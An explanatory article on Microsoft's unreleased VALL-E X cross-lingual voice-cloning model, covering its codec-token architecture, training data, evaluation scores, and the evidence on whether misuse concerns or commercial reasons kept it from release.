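# VALL-E X: Microsoft's unreleased model for speaking another language in a person's own voice

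## How does VALL-E X make a person speak a language they do not know?

VALL-E X is a speech-synthesis model for English and Chinese. It takes a short recording of someone speaking one of the two languages and a text in the other, and produces audio of that text in the person's own voice, even if they don't know the language. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, a team of thirteen at Microsoft, described it on 7 March 2023 in the paper *Speak Foreign Languages with Your Own Voice*. Microsoft released the paper and a page of audio samples, but not the model.

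### Voice cloning across languages

Text-to-speech (TTS) software turns written text into spoken audio. *Voice Cloning* (Azzuni and El Saddik, 2025) defines voice cloning as replicating a specific person's voice with a TTS system. One way to do this is to train an existing model further on recordings of that person, which requires a new training run for every voice. Zero-shot cloning needs no further training, only a single short recording of the speaker, who need not be in the training data. That recording and its transcript form the prompt.

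Cloning a voice into another language is harder, mostly because the ideal training data, recordings of thousands of people who each speak two languages, is rare. *Learning to Speak Fluently in a Foreign Language*, a 2019 Google paper by Zhang, Weiss and colleagues, pointed out that if each training speaker uses only one language, identity is "perfectly correlated" with language, so a model has little information for separating voice from accent. The Google system could transfer voices between English, Spanish and Mandarin, but only the voices of its training speakers. Chinese listeners remarked that an English voice from the version trained on the least data sounded like "a foreigner speaking Chinese". Listeners did not fully separate voice from accent either. English-speaking raters often thought heavily accented synthetic Chinese sounded more like the original English speaker than fluent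 Chinese in the same voice did.

Weak speaker similarity and foreign accents were still common complaints when Microsoft took up the problem in 2023. The shortage of data also continued after VALL-E X. In *Region-Aware Masking for Accent-Robust Cross-Lingual Text-to-Speech* (2026), Li, Mehta and colleagues at Netflix write that recordings of the same speaker in two languages are still scarce and expensive to collect at scale.

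### VALL-E and its codes

VALL-E X extends VALL-E, an English-only model that an overlapping Microsoft team had published two months earlier. Most text-to-speech (TTS) systems of the time predicted a mel spectrogram, a table of how much energy the sound has in each frequency band at each moment, and a second network turned the table into a waveform. VALL-E, introduced in *Neural Codec Language Models are Zero-Shot Text to Speech Synthesizers* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2023), instead predicts a sequence of discrete codes, known as acoustic tokens, much as a text model predicts words. This let the team use a very large, untidy training set and prompt the model instead of retraining it, as is done with text models. VALL-E was trained on 60,000 hours of data, while earlier TTS systems had used at most 600.

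Raw audio is impractical for a model to predict directly. At the 24,000 samples per second that VALL-E uses, with 16 bits per sample, a model would have to choose among 65,536 values 24,000 times for each second of speech. VALL-E and VALL-E X therefore use EnCodec, a neural codec (a network that compresses audio into codes and rebuilds audio from them). Défossez, Copet and colleagues built EnCodec at Meta AI and described it in *High Fidelity Neural Audio Compression* (2022). Its encoder turns each second of audio into 75 frames, one for every 320 samples, and each frame is a vector (a list of numbers). A quantizer then replaces each vector with a few entries from fixed lists called codebooks, and a decoder turns the entries back into sound.

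A single codebook would be far too large. *SoundStream* (Zeghidour, Luebs and colleagues, 2021), which describes the earlier Google codec whose quantizer EnCodec adopts, gives the arithmetic. At 6,000 bits and 75 frames per second, each frame gets 80 bits, and one codebook covering every 80-bit pattern would need 2<sup>80</sup> entries, more than a trillion trillion. Residual quantization instead uses eight codebooks of 1,024 entries, each contributing 10 of the 80 bits. The quantizer finds the entry in the first codebook nearest to the frame's vector, subtracts it, looks up the remainder in the second codebook, and repeats this through all eight. With plain numbers in place of vectors, 3.76 might become 4 in a first codebook of whole numbers, leaving −0.24, which becomes −0.2 in a second codebook of tenths. Adding up the chosen entries gives a close approximation of the original, in this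 case 3.8.

Each frame becomes eight codes, one per layer, and each code has 1,024 possible values. The first layer captures broad properties, including the speaker's identity, and the later layers add finer acoustic detail. Wang and colleagues therefore built their model with one network for the first layer and another for the remaining seven.

### The steps in VALL-E X

VALL-E X keeps this design and adds a second language. Suppose an English speaker is to utter a Chinese sentence.

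1. A pronunciation lexicon converts the transcript of the English recording, and the Chinese text, into phonemes, the units of speech sound.
2. EnCodec's encoder turns the English recording into eight layers of codes.
3. An autoregressive Transformer, which produces one code at a time and feeds each back in before predicting the next, generates the first layer of codes for the Chinese speech.
4. A non-autoregressive Transformer, which produces all the codes of a layer at once, fills in layers 2 to 8, each on the basis of the layers below it.
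5. EnCodec's decoder converts the finished codes into a waveform.

Zhang and colleagues trained the two Transformers separately. For the autoregressive one, the quantity to minimise is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MAR}} = -\log \prod_{i=1}^{N} p\left(a_{i,1} \mid \langle \mathcal{S}, \mathcal{A}_{<i,1} \rangle; \phi_{\text{MAR}}\right)$$

Here $\mathcal{S}$ is the phoneme sequence of a training utterance, and $N$ is the number of frames in the utterance. The first-layer code of frame $i$ is $a_{i,1}$, and $\mathcal{A}_{<i,1}$ is the sequence of all first-layer codes before it. Angle brackets show that the sequences inside are joined end to end. The network is $\phi_{\text{MAR}}$, where MAR stands for "multi-lingual autoregressive". The probability that the network assigns to the correct code is $p$, and the loss falls as this probability rises.

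The non-autoregressive network has an objective of the same kind:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{MNAR}} = \sum_{l=2}^{8} \log p\left(\mathcal{A}_{:,l} \mid \langle \mathcal{S}, \tilde{\mathcal{A}}_{:,1:8}, \mathcal{A}_{:,1:l-1} \rangle; \phi_{\text{MNAR}}\right)$$

Here $l$ is the layer, $\mathcal{A}_{:,l}$ is all the codes of that layer across the utterance, and $\mathcal{A}_{:,1:l-1}$ is the layers beneath it. $\tilde{\mathcal{A}}_{:,1:8}$ holds all eight layers of a different sentence by the same speaker, as a sample of the voice. For this sample, the team used the preceding sentence in the dataset, which usually came from the same paragraph and so had the same pace and background. The paper prints this formula without a minus sign, so training raises its value. To save computation, each training step worked on one randomly chosen layer.

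To generate speech, the first network draws codes from

$$\hat{a}^{t}_{i,1} \sim p\left(a^{t}_{i,1} \mid \langle \mathcal{S}^{s}, \mathcal{S}^{t}, \mathcal{A}^{s}_{:,1}, \mathcal{A}^{t}_{<i,1} \rangle; \phi_{\text{MAR}}\right), \quad i = 1, 2, \ldots$$

The superscript $s$ marks the source language, that of the recording, and $t$ the target language. The hat marks a code that the model has generated, and the sign $\sim$ means that it comes from a random draw weighted by the probabilities. Drawing stops when an end marker comes up. The second network then takes the most probable codes for each higher layer:

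$$\mathcal{A}^{t}_{:,l} = \underset{\mathcal{A}^{t}_{:,l}}{\operatorname{argmax}}\; p\left(\mathcal{A}^{t}_{:,l} \mid \langle \mathcal{S}^{t}, \mathcal{A}^{s}_{:,1:8}, \mathcal{A}^{t}_{:,1:l-1} \rangle; \phi_{\text{MNAR}}\right), \quad l = 2, \ldots, 8$$

By this stage, the model no longer uses the source phonemes. It uses all eight layers of the source recording in place of the neighbouring sentence used in training.

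Because the first layer is sampled randomly, the same prompt and text can produce different readings. Wang and colleagues chose random sampling for VALL-E because they found that beam search, which keeps only the most probable sequences, could send the model into an endless loop. The autoregressive design also does not ensure that the network voices each phoneme exactly once, and VALL-E sometimes slurred, dropped or repeated words.

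### Why the voice crosses over

VALL-E X can do this because the first generation formula resembles the first training formula. In training, the autoregressive network received the phonemes of a whole utterance and the codes of its opening, and had to predict the next code. In generation, it receives two sets of phonemes end to end, then the codes for the first set only. This input looks like one long utterance whose audio stops partway through, so the network continues the audio.

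Each training utterance has a single speaker, so continuing it in a different voice would have been a bad prediction. Training therefore pushed the network to match the voice of the preceding codes. The network also learned which codes go with which phonemes. When it continues an English recording into Chinese phonemes, it takes the sounds from the remaining phonemes and the voice from the earlier codes. The method doesn't need recordings of the same person in both languages, so the English and Chinese speakers in the training data can be different people.

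An experiment on VALL-E supports this division of labour, because the acoustic prompt affected the voice much more than the words. When Wang and colleagues removed only the acoustic prompt from the autoregressive network, the share of wrong words stayed at 5.9%, but speaker similarity, measured automatically on a scale from −1 to 1, fell from 0.585 to 0.236.

It also helps that Zhang and colleagues wrote the phonemes of both languages in a single set based on the International Phonetic Alphabet, so a sound that occurs in both can have the same symbol.

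One weakness is that no training utterance began in English and ended in Chinese, so the network has to go beyond its examples when the language changes. Li and colleagues describe the same mismatch in a different family of TTS models, which learn by reconstructing masked stretches of audio. In training, the speech around the gap is always in the same language as the missing audio. When the models generate speech in a new language, the surrounding speech is in a different one, and they copy the speaker's accent along with the voice. This argument concerns masked models, but it carries over fairly easily to VALL-E X.

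### The language ID

To control the accent, Microsoft gave VALL-E X a language ID, a label for the language it should speak. The model turns the ID into a vector and adds it to the numerical representation of the acoustic tokens in the autoregressive network. Without the ID, a network trained on two languages at once may generate acoustic tokens that suit the wrong one. English and Chinese are also hard to combine because pitch distinguishes words in Chinese but not in English. In Microsoft's tests, the correct ID made the accent markedly weaker. Its demonstration page, *VALL-E Family*, lets visitors compare output from the same recording with an English ID and a Chinese ID.

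Google's 2019 system already had a similar language input, and such inputs have not fully eliminated foreign accents. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found that accents still came through in *X-Voice*, a cloning model for 30 languages, when the language ID was attached only to the text, so they also fed the ID into a second part of the network. *Phrase-Localized Language-Contrastive Guidance* (2026) reports foreign accents even in OmniVoice, which covers more than 600 languages, so supporting more languages is evidently not enough on its own to separate voice from accent.

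### Training data and set-up

The English data came from LibriLight, about 60,000 hours of audiobook recordings without transcripts. Zhang and colleagues trained a speech recogniser on LibriSpeech, a smaller transcribed collection, and used its output, including its errors, as the transcripts for LibriLight. The Chinese data came from WenetSpeech, more than 10,000 hours of transcribed speech from many kinds of source. By the team's comparison, every previous cross-lingual TTS system had used less than 13,000 hours in total. There was roughly six times as much English as Chinese, and most of the English was read aloud, which covers a narrower range of speech than conversation. Wang and colleagues had already listed LibriLight's reading style as a limitation of VALL-E.

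Each of the two Transformers has 12 layers. The team trained them for 800,000 steps on 32 Nvidia V100 GPUs. VALL-E was trained for the same number of steps on half as many GPUs. At each step, the autoregressive network processed up to 120 seconds of speech per GPU, or 64 minutes across all 32. That adds up to about 850,000 hours over the full run, or about twelve passes through the data. The second network used more memory, so it processed 66 seconds of speech per GPU at each step.

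### From speech synthesis to translation

VALL-E X does not translate, so it needs a text already in the target language, along with a transcript of the recording. For speech-to-speech translation, Zhang and colleagues ran an adapted version of Microsoft's SpeechUT model before it and named the combination VALL-E X Trans.

This front end has a speech encoder, a phoneme encoder, and a decoder. The team first trained it on transcribed speech and about 73 million pairs of translated sentences from conversation, film and television subtitles, and news. They then fine-tuned it on speech with phonemes in both languages. Much of the fine-tuning data was machine-generated. For Chinese to English, the team translated the WenetSpeech transcripts with their own model.

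In use, the encoders produce the phonemes of what the speaker said, and the decoder produces the phonemes of the translation. VALL-E X needs both sequences, and EnCodec supplies the voice from the same recording, so the user provides only speech. VALL-E X cannot correct a bad translation because it uses the speaker's voice to say whatever phonemes it receives.

### A worked example, and the "3 seconds"

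For example, VALL-E X might receive a 5-second English recording and a Chinese sentence that takes 4 seconds to say. At 75 frames per second and eight codes per frame, the recording becomes 375 frames, or 3,000 codes. The autoregressive network receives the 375 first-layer codes and both sets of phonemes. It then makes about 300 predictions in sequence, one for each frame of the new speech, and a last one for the end marker. The second network runs seven times and adds 300 codes on each pass. EnCodec's decoder turns the resulting 2,400 codes into 96,000 audio samples.

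If the first network generated every layer itself, it would need 2,400 predictions in a row instead of 300. It still makes those 300 one after another because the length of the output isn't known beforehand. People speak at very different speeds, as Wang and colleagues noted, and a network that works frame by frame can determine the length as it goes. Once the first layer exists, the length is fixed, so each of the other layers can be generated in one pass.

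The 5 seconds in this example are arbitrary. The well-known figure of 3 seconds comes from the VALL-E paper, which reports cloning a voice from a recording of that length, and is not a measured minimum for VALL-E X. When Zhang and colleagues tested VALL-E X on cross-lingual TTS, they used the whole source utterance as the prompt and chose English utterances of 4 to 10 seconds. A longer prompt probably helps, because when Wang and colleagues gave VALL-E prompts of 3, 5 and 10 seconds from 108 speakers, the average similarity scores were 0.382, 0.423 and 0.484.

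## How well did it work in Microsoft's tests?

Microsoft compared VALL-E X with one earlier text-to-speech model, YourTTS, and VALL-E X did better on every measure. It made about half as many word errors and sounded more like the person it was copying. But its output resembled the speaker much less than a real person's speech in one language resembles their speech in another. The scores date from early 2023, so they can't be used to judge current systems.

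### English speech in Chinese voices

In their largest test, Zhang and colleagues paired each of 1,373 English sentences from LibriSpeech with a random Chinese recording from EMIME, a bilingual speech database. Using the recording as a prompt, VALL-E X had to generate the English sentence in the Chinese speaker's voice. The test covered few voices because the team's EMIME set had only 14 speakers.

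*YourTTS* (Casanova, Weber and colleagues, 2021) presented the baseline as a zero-shot model for several languages. YourTTS condenses a voice into a single list of numbers, whereas VALL-E X continues from the recording itself. The same group's follow-up paper, *ASR data augmentation in low-resource settings using cross-lingual multi-speaker TTS* (2022), lists the original training languages as English, French and Brazilian Portuguese, so YourTTS, unlike VALL-E X, was not trained on Chinese. The comparison can't show how much of VALL-E X's lead came from its design and how much from its data.

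To measure intelligibility, the team ran the generated audio through a speech recogniser and compared the transcript with the intended text. The word error rate is the number of wrong, missing and added words as a percentage of the words in the intended text. It was 4.07% for VALL-E X and 8.53% for YourTTS, or roughly one error in 25 words against one in 12. Recognisers also make mistakes, so even real speech doesn't score zero. *VioLA* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2023), a later Microsoft paper, reports 1.98% for real recordings from LibriSpeech.

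The team compared each system's speech with the Chinese prompts using a speaker-verification model, which scores how alike two voices are, from −1 to 1. VALL-E X averaged 0.36 and YourTTS 0.30. VALL-E X scored 3.54 and YourTTS 3.36 on NISQA, a program that estimates how natural speech sounds.

Listeners then judged 50 randomly chosen samples. On a scale from 1 to 5 for similarity to the prompt, VALL-E X averaged 4.00 and YourTTS 3.42. The paper gives ±0.20 and ±0.19 beside these averages without defining the figures, but if they are margins of error, the difference is too large to be chance. Native speakers also compared the two systems' speech overall, on a scale from −3 (much worse) to +3 (much better), and rated VALL-E X 0.24 higher. That lead is small and the paper gives no margin for it, so the evidence for better speech overall is weaker than the evidence for a closer voice.

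### Chinese speech in English voices

In the opposite direction, the team used recordings from 40 LibriSpeech speakers as prompts. It had only 149 Chinese sentences, so it repeated them to make 1,373 items. VALL-E X had a word error rate of 8.52, a speaker score of 0.29 and a naturalness score of 3.36. There was no baseline because YourTTS doesn't support Chinese, and the team reported no listener ratings for this test.

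The Chinese score of 8.52 is hard to compare with the English score of 4.07. Written Chinese has no spaces between words, so the result depends on what counts as a word, and the paper names no separate recogniser for Chinese. The test shows that VALL-E X could produce mostly intelligible Chinese, but not whether it did so better than other systems of the time.

### Speech-to-speech translation

To test translation, the team used 25 sentences that each of the 14 EMIME speakers had recorded in both languages, for a total of 350 test items. The baseline was a speech recogniser, a text translator and YourTTS run in sequence.

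The main measure was BLEU, which scores a translation from 0 to 100 by how many words and short phrases it shares with a reference translation. The team applied it to a speech recogniser's transcript of the generated speech, so bad translation and unclear pronunciation both lower the score. A correct translation also loses points if its wording differs from the reference.

| Measure | Baseline, Chinese to English | VALL-E X Trans, Chinese to English | VALL-E X Trans, English to Chinese |
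|---|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 27.49 | 30.66 | 34.45 |
| BLEU when given the correct translation | 80.30 | 86.78 | 84.00 |
| Speaker score against the prompt | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.48 |
| Speaker score against the person's real speech in the target language | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.53 |
| Similarity, rated by listeners | 3.06 ± 0.14 | 4.12 ± 0.13 | 3.94 ± 0.15 |
| Quality, rated by listeners | 3.81 ± 0.19 | 3.87 ± 0.21 | 3.48 ± 0.13 |

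In the second row, both systems received the correct text and only had to say it, so the scores compare their speech rather than their translation. VALL-E X led by 6.48 points, compared with 3.17 in the full task. Zhang and colleagues credit the higher BLEU to their method of translating speech directly into phonemes, but clearer speech could explain much of it.

Listeners rated 56 items, four from each speaker. The similarity scores, 4.12 against 3.06, show the widest gap between the two systems in any of the listening tests. The difference in quality, 3.87 against 3.81, is within the margin of error.

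Real English recordings scored 3.92 for quality, so VALL-E X seems to come close to human speech. But the people in those recordings were reading a second language. In Wester and Liang's *The EMIME Mandarin Bilingual Database*, which describes how the recordings were made, native English listeners judged all the male Mandarin speakers to have a strong foreign accent. If their accents lowered the ratings, 3.92 was easier to approach than a native speaker's score would have been. In Chinese, the speakers' first language, real recordings scored 3.88 and VALL-E X only 3.48, a difference well outside the margins of error.

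### How close is 0.37 to the real speaker?

EMIME provides a baseline for interpreting the speaker scores because it has recordings of the same people speaking both Chinese and English. Their real recordings in the two languages scored 0.58 against each other. From Chinese to English, the output of VALL-E X scored 0.37 against the prompt, which is 0.21 below the baseline. From English to Chinese, it scored 0.48, which is 0.10 below.

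The paper's text says English to Chinese is far from this upper bound, but this is probably a mistake for Chinese to English, where the table of results shows a larger shortfall. The same sentence in the paper describes the scores against the prompt and against the real target speech as similar, which also fits Chinese to English (both 0.37) better than English to Chinese (0.48 and 0.53).

The higher score for Chinese output may also be a poor guide to results for native English speakers. EMIME's English prompts came from native Mandarin speakers, so VALL-E X was generating speech in their first language. When the prompts came from LibriSpeech's English audiobook readers, the score for Chinese output was only 0.29. The sentences and recording conditions differed too, but 0.29 is probably the better estimate for an English speaker.

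The 0.58 ceiling also depends on the verification model used to compute the score. In *Closed-Loop Dual-Reference Guidance for Accent Control in Cross-Lingual Voice Cloning*, Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) scored the same accent-reduced speech with two verification models of identical design. Likeness fell by 0.104 according to the model trained on the VoxCeleb2 collection, but by only 0.020 according to the one trained on Chinese speakers. A score such as 0.37 is therefore useful mainly for comparison with other scores from the same model.

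The results also depend on chance, because VALL-E X reads a text differently each time. When Wang, Zhou and colleagues retested it for VioLA, they generated each English sentence five times from a Chinese prompt and kept one version. Choosing the version most like the speaker gave a speaker score of 0.49 and a BLEU of 69.37. Taking word errors into account too gave 0.44 and 83.99, so the versions closest to the speaker's voice seem to have often been less clear. The original paper mentions no such selection, and its comparable scores, with the correct text supplied, were 0.39 and 86.78.

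The retest also included English speech from English prompts. Averaged over both ways of choosing, VALL-E X scored 0.51 with English prompts and 0.47 with Chinese prompts, while real speech scored 0.67 and 0.58. The test sets differ, so the comparison is rough, but VALL-E X fell at least as far short of real speech when the language stayed the same. Much of the lost likeness therefore seems to come from cloning the voice rather than changing its language.

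### Less accent, less likeness

To test the language ID, Zhang and colleagues ran the translation task with the correct ID, with no ID, and with the source language's ID. Listeners rated the accent of 20 samples in each output language from 1 (clearly foreign) to 5 (fully native).

| Direction | Language ID | Accent rating | Speaker score | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese to English | Correct | 4.10 | 0.37 | 30.66 |
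| Chinese to English | None | 2.98 | 0.41 | 29.04 |
| Chinese to English | Wrong | 2.55 | 0.41 | 29.07 |
| English to Chinese | Correct | 4.03 | 0.48 | 34.45 |
| English to Chinese | None | 2.35 | 0.49 | 30.86 |
| English to Chinese | Wrong | 2.25 | 0.50 | 29.70 |

From Chinese to English, the correct label raised the accent rating from 2.98 to 4.10 and lowered the speaker score from 0.41 to 0.37. Zhang and colleagues concluded that the label reduces how much information passes from the prompt to the output, so a model without it keeps more of the original sound. That sound includes the accent, so if the verification model's score depends partly on accent, removing the accent will lower the score even when the voice is otherwise unchanged.

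People may not notice a drop of this size. When Zheng and colleagues reduced French accents in English speech, the similarity score from one verification model fell by about 0.05. They then asked listeners which version sounded more like the speaker. Listeners chose the accent-reduced version in 13 of 60 comparisons and the original in 16, a difference that chance could easily produce. The other 31 were ties. The 0.04 drop for VALL-E X comes from a different verification model, so the two figures aren't directly comparable, but the listeners' responses are a reason not to read much into it.

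Larger reductions in accent make the voice sound less like the speaker's. Cho and Lee (2026), in *Accent Analogy Guidance*, found that changing how strongly a cloning model follows the recording and the text mostly improves either accent or likeness to the speaker while worsening the other. Their own method kept more of the voice at the same level of accent. But when 12 listeners compared it with a more accented setting of the same model, they picked the more accented version as closer to the speaker in 77% of the answers that expressed a preference. Xu and colleagues also list the balance between accent and voice as unfinished work in X-Voice.

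The accent result for VALL-E X is large but rests on few samples, and the paper gives no margins of error for it. The team also didn't collect accent ratings for YourTTS. The test therefore shows that the label worked, but it can't support the paper's broader claim that earlier systems have "foreign" accents while VALL-E X has a "native" one.

### What the tests left open

Zhang and colleagues reported no listener ratings or error rates for two of the model's advertised abilities, keeping a speaker's emotion in translation and speaking sentences that mix languages. They wrote that emotion carried over "to a certain extent". Microsoft's demonstration page has translated samples of neutral, amused, sleepy, angry and disgusted speech, and five sentences that mix Chinese and English. The samples show that both abilities sometimes worked, but not how often they failed. The paper's abstract also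 mentions keeping the acoustic environment of the recording, which the team didn't measure separately.

The measured results cover only one pair of languages. YourTTS supplied the voice in both baselines, so the tests don't show how VALL-E X compared with other cloning systems. The paper also doesn't give the number of listeners, which *Good practices for evaluation of synthesized speech* (2025) recommends reporting. The number matters because a few people's rating habits can shift an average. *Rethinking MUSHRA* (2024), a study of a different rating method, found that in tests with fewer than 40 listeners and 40 samples, adding listeners improved the reliability of the system rankings more than adding samples did.

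Nobody outside Microsoft could repeat the tests on the unreleased original. *PolyVoice* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2023), a ByteDance paper published three months after Microsoft's paper, borrowed the VALL-E X approach and compared ByteDance's system with VALL-E X on EMIME, using scores copied from Microsoft's paper. ByteDance's system had a speaker score of 0.38 against 0.37 for VALL-E X, and a BLEU of 29.40 against 30.66. ByteDance calculated its BLEU with its own speech recogniser, so differences this small can't show which system was better.

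## Did Microsoft withhold it because of misuse?

Microsoft may have withheld VALL-E X because people could misuse it, but it appears never to have said so. It did warn of misuse, and journalists often treated that warning as the reason. The warning is some evidence that they were right, as is Microsoft's handling of its later speech systems. But much of the same evidence would also fit a commercial motive, or a research group that didn't get round to publishing its code.

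### What Microsoft published

The VALL-E X paper has no ethics section and no mention of releasing code or a model. The only plans in it are for more data and more languages. Microsoft instead warns of two risks on the demonstration page, "spoofing voice identification" (fooling a system that recognises people by their voice) and "impersonating a specific speaker".

Microsoft writes on the VALL-E X page that its experiments assumed the user agrees to be the target speaker. It adds that any real-world version that works on new speakers should include a protocol to ensure that they approve the use of their voice, and a model that detects synthetic speech. Microsoft describes the page as "for research demonstration purposes only" and directs anyone who suspects abuse to a reporting portal. It does not explain there why the model is not available to download.

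A downloadable model could hardly meet the first of these conditions, because anyone running it on their own computer can skip a consent step, whereas a company running it on its own servers can refuse a request. An open release would therefore probably have conflicted with Microsoft's own advice. But Microsoft could have given the same advice if it was withholding the model for commercial reasons.

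Microsoft also uses this statement, with only the model's name changed, on its project page for the whole VALL-E family and again for VALL-E 2, a successor from 2024. The reused wording is therefore weak evidence about its decision on VALL-E X in particular.

The VALL-E paper of January 2023 has a shorter statement under "Broader impacts". In it, Wang and colleagues named the same two risks, wrote that it was possible to build a detector for VALL-E's output, and promised to put Microsoft's AI principles into practice "when further developing the models". They did not mention the speaker's approval or say whether they would release the model. The paper's first page gives the address of the research group's public code repository.

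### How the press supplied a reason

The misuse explanation became common with VALL-E. Ars Technica wrote in January 2023 that Microsoft had not provided the code, "perhaps" because of the model's potential for mischief and deception. AI Business' *Microsoft's VALL-E Generates Speech From Just 3 Seconds of Audio* suggested that the model's ability to imitate a speaker "could be" the reason.

Other writers left out the caution. Dupré's *New Microsoft AI Can Clone Your Voice From Three Seconds of Audio* cites the Ars Technica story but reports that Microsoft itself said it was holding back the code "due to" the "potential risks in misuse of the model". The second phrase comes from the VALL-E paper, which uses it to describe what people might do with the model and then suggests a detector as the remedy. Dupré also reported that Microsoft was working on a detector, although Wang and colleagues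 had written only that building one was possible.

According to Esteem Stream's *Microsoft’s AI Can Translate Your Voice Into Foreign Languages*, Microsoft knew VALL-E X could be misused and had "therefore" not released it. On a web page summarising the technology, the Royal Australian Air Force also gives misuse as the reason VALL-E's code is unavailable.

Some reporters noted instead how little Microsoft had said. *Microsoft Previews Audio Cloning AI System* (Curry, 2023) reported on 31 January that the company had not confirmed whether it planned to make VALL-E public or what it was for. Slator, a language industry trade publication, reported in *Microsoft VALL-E X Voice Replicator* that Microsoft had disclosed little about its intentions for VALL-E X and had "not yet released the code". These accounts are closest to what Microsoft had published.

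### Habit and business

The Microsoft group behind VALL-E released only some of its models. In early 2023, its GitHub page listed 18 announcements tagged as model releases, dated from June 2021 to November 2022 and covering tasks such as translation and reading scanned documents. The VALL-E announcement had no such tag and linked only to audio samples. Announcements of several models with no obvious connection to impersonation also lacked the tag, including the one for BEiT-3, which handles images and text.

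A Hugging Face user compiled a list, *Microsoft Papers with no code/data release*, of 12 papers with missing code or data. VALL-E is on it because its folder in the group's repository was empty. The user found four more empty folders in the same repository, for work on translation, images, and documents. Fear of voice cloning can't explain those, so an empty folder is weak evidence that the group was worried about misuse.

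However, in October 2021 the group released WavLM, a model for analysing speech, and Microsoft later used a version of it to compute the speaker scores for VALL-E X. The group released a model that helps recognise voices but did not release the one that copies them. Concern about misuse would explain the difference, although two models are too few to establish a policy.

Microsoft may also have had a commercial reason to withhold VALL-E X. It already sold Custom Neural Voice, a service that creates synthetic voices for brands. *Azure AI Speech launches Personal Voice in preview* (Liao, 2023) lists Vodafone, Swisscom, Progressive and Duolingo among the service's customers. A free model that could copy a voice from one recording might have competed with it. No public evidence shows that this affected Microsoft's decision, but it would be an ordinary reason for a company to withhold a model.

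### Clearer statements in 2024

Microsoft states on the demonstration page for VALL-E 2 that it currently has no plans to put that model into a product or widen public access. The VALL-E X page has no such statement. In *VALL-E 2*, an article for Microsoft's research laboratory in Asia, Liu repeats the statement and calls the model "purely a research project". Liu then describes the risks of misuse and Microsoft's six principles for responsible AI, but doesn't give either as the reason for the lack of access.

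Live Science's *AI speech generator 'reaches human parity'* nevertheless reported that Microsoft would not release VALL-E 2 because of potential misuse. Its headline said scientists considered the model "too dangerous to release". This inference is better founded than the one about VALL-E X, because Microsoft had at least ruled out wider access for the time being in the same statement as the warning.

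VALL-E 2 was also more capable. Microsoft reported that it matched or surpassed human recordings on two standard English datasets. In one test covering 40 speakers, listeners rated its output 4.61 out of 5 for similarity to the speaker, against 4.13 for real recordings. With margins of error of ±0.19 and ±0.32, the two ranges overlap slightly, so the test doesn't establish that the copies sounded more like the speakers than the real recordings did. It does suggest that listeners could not have identified the copies by similarity alone.

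In April 2024, Microsoft explicitly said why it was withholding a different system, VASA-1, which animates a photograph of a face so that it appears to speak. Biometric Update's *Microsoft teases easy video deepfake tool declines to release it* quotes the company as having no plans for a demo, a product or further technical details "until we are certain that the technology will be used responsibly". Microsoft had written nothing comparable about VALL-E X 13 months earlier. It may have had the same concern then without stating it, but the VASA-1 statement doesn't establish whether it did.

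### Was the worry realistic?

By the time VALL-E X appeared, people had already misused a tool from ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning start-up, in both of the ways Microsoft warned about. ElevenLabs had opened the tool to beta testers in early 2023. Slator reported that people used it to produce fake recordings of celebrities "spewing hate speech" and to pass a bank's voice check. They also made joke recordings of US presidents trash-talking over video games.

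The bank case was an experiment by the journalist Joseph Cox, who reported for Vice in February 2023 that he had got into his own Lloyds Bank account with a synthetic copy of his voice. It showed that a voice check in real use could fail, but not how often criminals succeeded or whether VALL-E X would have passed the same check.

Later research suggests that people are poor at spotting voice clones too. In *People Are Poorly Equipped to Detect AI-Powered Voice Clones* (2025), Barrington, Cooper and Farid played listeners real voices and AI-generated copies. Listeners judged a copy to be the same person as the original about 80% of the time, and correctly identified an AI-generated voice as artificial only about 60% of the time. The copies came from a more recent commercial system, so these rates can't be applied to VALL-E X, but they make the concern about impersonation look well founded.

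The ability to change language is probably more useful for impersonating public figures than for fooling someone's relatives. Relatives usually know which languages a person speaks, so a sudden call in fluent Chinese would make many of them suspicious. People who know a public figure only from recordings have less reason to doubt a speech in a new language.

### Selling cloning to approved customers

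Eight months after the VALL-E X paper, Microsoft offered businesses a similar tool. On 15 November 2023, Liao announced a preview of Personal Voice, a feature of the company's Azure cloud service. It copies a voice from a one-minute sample and can speak 100 languages in that voice. VALL-E X covered only two languages but worked from shorter recordings.

Anyone could listen to the ready-made samples, but people needed permission to try the feature with their own voice. A business that wanted to build it into an application had to register and describe its intended use. Each speaker had to record a statement acknowledging that the business would create and use a copy of their voice. Microsoft also added watermarks, hidden signals in the audio that show whether the speech came from its service and which voice was used.

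These rules are close to what Microsoft had recommended on the VALL-E X page. The recorded statement serves as the approval protocol, and the watermark makes synthetic speech detectable. But the watermark works only for audio from Microsoft's own service, not for clones made with other tools.

Liao says Microsoft restricted access to Personal Voice because it wanted to protect people's rights and counter harmful deepfakes. This is stronger evidence of a misuse concern than anything on the VALL-E X page, and it dates from the same year. But Personal Voice is a commercial service, and restricted access also lets Microsoft charge for each use. Its limits therefore can't show whether safety or revenue mattered more in the earlier decision about VALL-E X.

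At first, Microsoft approved only entertainment dubbing and applications in which the customer controls what the voice says, such as a voice assistant or a game character. Those applications could not use the voice to read open-ended or user-written text, or let users share the audio outside the application.

The same announcement promotes speech translation that would let people in a conversation be heard in other languages "with their true voice". But a live conversation is open-ended, so this use seems to fall outside both categories. Under these terms, customers still couldn't simply start using the kind of translation VALL-E X had demonstrated, though they could write to Microsoft about uses the list didn't cover.

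Microsoft already restricted access to Custom Neural Voice before Personal Voice. *Are you talking to me?*, a Microsoft article about using the service for characters such as Bugs Bunny, explains that customers had to apply for approval. "General availability" meant that the service was ready for commercial use in more regions, not that the general public could use it. Personal Voice reached general availability in May 2024, also with restricted access.

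It is unclear how much of VALL-E X is in Personal Voice. Liao (2024) announced new models for the service in January 2024, in *Azure AI Speech launches new zero-shot TTS models for Personal Voice*. Microsoft named VALL-E (X) among the research advances behind models of this kind, but did not say that Personal Voice runs on it. The company upgraded Personal Voice in 2025. In August of that year, it introduced MAI-Voice-1, a speech model for its Copilot assistant, without publishing the weights.

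### VibeVoice: released, then removed

That same month, however, Microsoft published the code and weights for VibeVoice, a TTS model that generates long conversations between several speakers and can copy voices from samples. In September it removed the TTS code, saying that people had used the tool in ways inconsistent with its intended purpose. Microsoft didn't describe the incidents, so outsiders can't judge how serious they were.

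The three systems compare as follows.

| System | Who could use it | Safeguards | Microsoft's stated reason for limiting access |
|---|---|---|---|
| VALL-E X, 2023 | Nobody outside Microsoft; the public could hear samples | No public access to the model | None |
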